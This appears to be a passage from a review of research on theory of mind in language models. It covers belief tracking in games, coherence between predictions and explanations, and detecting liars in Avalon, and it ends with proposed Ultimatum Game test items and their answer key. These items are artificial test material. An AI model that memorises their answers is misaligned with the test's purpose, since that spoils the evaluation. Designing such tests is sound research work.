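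Researchers also disagree about how much the false-belief task reveals about people. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that scores agree poorly with other measures of mentalizing and predict little else. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite evidence that people score similarly on a retest and that scores are related to everyday skills such as detecting lies. Even if the second view is right, those links were found in people, and a model could pass without having the related skills.

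### Acting on someone else's belief

Some researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about beliefs, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act on them. *EnactToM* tests functional theory of mind with 300 tasks in a simulated household, each formally checked for how many layers of belief it requires. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes SimpleToM, which tests both abilities. The model first answers whether a character is aware of something, such as a hidden defect in her groceries, and then uses that answer to predict or judge what she does.

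In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had 28 models play a team game. The model reads about people who walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers. It then learns which player will name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, the model can pass for free, or spend half a point to tell someone what a container holds or to ask someone.

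If a teammate missed the last move, telling her gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. If she already has the right answer, telling her loses half a point. If an opponent has to answer, the model should pass or lie. The best action therefore depends on what the other person believes and whether that person is a teammate or an opponent.

When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The best recent ones matched people at judging what others knew, but none could reliably recognise that it might itself have missed something. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect on every task. The human comparison involved only ten people, recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment, so it shows little except that people can do the tasks.

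Ackerman then examined why capable models failed when they couldn't write out their reasoning. The models were right 99.7% of the time when asked directly what a mistaken teammate believed. On the task that mixed true and false beliefs, they chose the right action only 64.3% of the time, when always telling the teammate would have scored 50%. Their usual mistake was to tell people things they already knew. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, the score rose to 97.4%. The models evidently understood the rules and the scoring, but had trouble keeping track of beliefs in a form they could act on.

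A second experiment addresses the objection that models only repeat patterns from their training text. Among models that answered without written reasoning, adding irrelevant events to the stories had little consistent effect, but adding more changes in what people knew or believed made the models less accurate. A model that matched a story's general look to a memorised answer should not be sensitive to belief changes in particular. Ackerman treats this as suggestive evidence that these models were tracking beliefs.

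Adapting to an unfamiliar opponent is also good evidence against pure recall, since GPT-5 could not have learned from its training data which of three programs it was about to face. It is weaker evidence of mentalizing, because a player can do better without forming accurate beliefs, as the small model trained on hide-and-seek did.

### Whether predictions and explanations agree

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) object to scoring only a final answer, because the score doesn't show whether the model worked out the beliefs that the answer depends on. When they had models list the facts and beliefs in a story, every model was less accurate about what the characters believed than about the facts.

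In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) looked instead for signs that a model's answers come from a single theory of how beliefs and wants lead to actions. Such a theory should be coherent, meaning that it combines beliefs, wants and costs systematically, and abstract, meaning that it works equally well in different settings. It should also be consistent, so that the model's explanations of actions match its predictions.

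In their first setting, a man stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o was given his beliefs about each container and which fruit he liked, then predicted where he would go. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket does. This is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and wants, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. The full theory fitted GPT-4o's answers better than this simple rule did, which suggests some coherence.

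The second setting uses the same logic with films instead of fruit. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the character likes action, romance or both. An abstract theory would give matching predictions in the two settings, but the predictions had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), but its inferences about wants hardly did (0.18).

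To test consistency, Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions to calculate the beliefs and wants it should have inferred from each action if it used one theory for both prediction and inference. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, reports how closely these matched what GPT-4o actually inferred about the film-goer, with a correlation of 0.57 for wants and 0.03 for beliefs.

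A more lenient test required only that GPT-4o, given the belief or want it had inferred, would predict the action it was explaining. With films, it passed 81 to 89% of the time. Muchovej and colleagues count this as a failure because they expected close to 100%. That seems too strict, because some of their scenarios include actions that make no sense. Someone who thinks the first film combines both genres has no reason to wait for the second, so even a perfect theory couldn't explain why he waited. The mismatch between the two settings is stronger evidence of a failure.

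All these results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to perform similarly but tested none, and later models may well do better. Their method doesn't depend on human answers being correct. A model with an unusual but stable theory of people would pass, and one that imitated people's answers without a stable theory would probably fail.

### Rules and players in Avalon

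In the board game Avalon, some players are secretly evil and can sabotage the teams sent on quests. A loyal player can sometimes identify them by logic alone. If she goes on a quest with one other person and it fails, her partner must be evil, whatever he says or thinks. In other situations she has to judge who is lying.

*AVCORP* (2026) separates the evidence in quest results from the evidence in dialogue, using 250 games whose dialogue a language model wrote. An investigator has to name the two evil players among the other four, and a random guess would be right one time in six. The quest results alone were enough to identify the pair in only 12 games, so an investigator who does well must be using what the players say.

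On 25 of these games, Claude Opus 5.5 identified both evil players 18 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 times, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 times and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12 times. Guessing would succeed about four times. But Qwen3 (8B), a far smaller model, improved from 12 to 18 after training on the other 225 games, which also matched the highest score.

In 20 games between real people, the trained model identified both evil players seven times, where guessing would succeed one time in ten. Without training, it identified them four times, or eight times with a different prompt. Its training had probably taught it more about how a language model writes liars than about how people lie. The larger models had no such training, so their scores are better evidence of a general skill, though their success with artificial dialogue may not carry over to people either. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues found in *Bayesian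 Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* that the largest reasoning models handled Avalon well only with extensive computation, and that smaller, faster versions did much worse.

### An illustration: did she think he lied?

The items below use a refused offer to illustrate how these lessons apply to the Ultimatum Game, and are not an existing test. They are meant to test whether an agent can attribute a belief in cheating to a responder or merely associates refusals with unfairness.

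Ana and Ben are about to divide a pie of 10 or 20 coins. Ana glimpses the size of the pie on a screen. After she looks away, the experimenter may change the size, and only Ben sees the new figure. Ana doesn't know it can change. Ben tells her the pie is 10 coins and offers her 3, and she refuses. Does Ana think Ben lied?

| Version | Ana saw | Actual pie | Did Ben lie? | Does Ana think he lied? |
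|---|---|---|---|---|
| False suspicion | 20 | 10 | No | Yes |
| True suspicion | 20 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Unnoticed lie | 10 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Known pie | 10 | 10 | No | No |

Ben's words, the offer and the refusal are the same every time, so none of them reveals the answer. An offer of 3 is also low enough that Ana might refuse it just because it is small. An agent that attributes every refusal to unfairness will always answer "no" and get two of the four right. An agent that attributes every refusal to cheating will always answer "yes" and also get two right. An agent that reports whether Ben really lied will get two right as well. An agent that guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

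An agent could still pass by noticing that Ana saw one number and heard another. Four additions to the false-suspicion version would make this harder:

- **Random offer.** Ana knows that a computer chose both the statement and the offer at random. She should think the statement is wrong, but not that Ben lied.
- **Uninformed proposer.** Ana knows that Ben never saw the screen and is guessing. She should think he is mistaken.
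- **Accepted offer.** Ana takes the 3 coins because she would rather have them than nothing. She should still think he lied.
- **Payoff question.** How many coins would Ben have kept if Ana had accepted? The answer is 7. Like the payoff questions in Chang and colleagues' test, this checks that the agent understands the game.

The word "thinks" can bias the answer, so some versions should ask what Ana would say if the experimenter asked her how many coins Ben had. The names, settings and order of events should also vary, and people should answer the same items.

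All these questions direct the agent's attention to Ana's beliefs, so they test only Wagner and colleagues' second step. To test the first, a researcher could ask why Ana refused. In the two suspicion versions, a good answer would mention that she thinks Ben lied, and perhaps also that the offer was small. In the known-pie version, an agent that brought up hidden money would be over-mentalizing.

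The agent could also play Ben. Suppose the pie really is 10, he has offered 5, and he can pay 1 coin to show Ana the current figure. Ana accepts an even split unless she thinks he is lying. Paying leaves him with 4 coins instead of nothing if she saw 20, but 4 instead of 5 if she saw 10. The pie and the offer are the same in both cases, so the right choice depends only on what Ana believes.

These versions tell the agent what Ana saw, but an onlooker often knows only that she refused. For that case, a researcher could check whether the agent's explanations agree with its predictions. Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that Ana thinks the pie is 10 or 20 coins. It predicts that she would refuse 3 coins 60% of the time if she thought the pie was 10, and 90% of the time if she thought it was 20. After a refusal, it should put the chance that she thought the pie was 20 at 0.9 / (0.9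 + 0.6) = 60%. An agent that answered 95% would be treating the refusal as much stronger evidence of that belief than its predictions imply.
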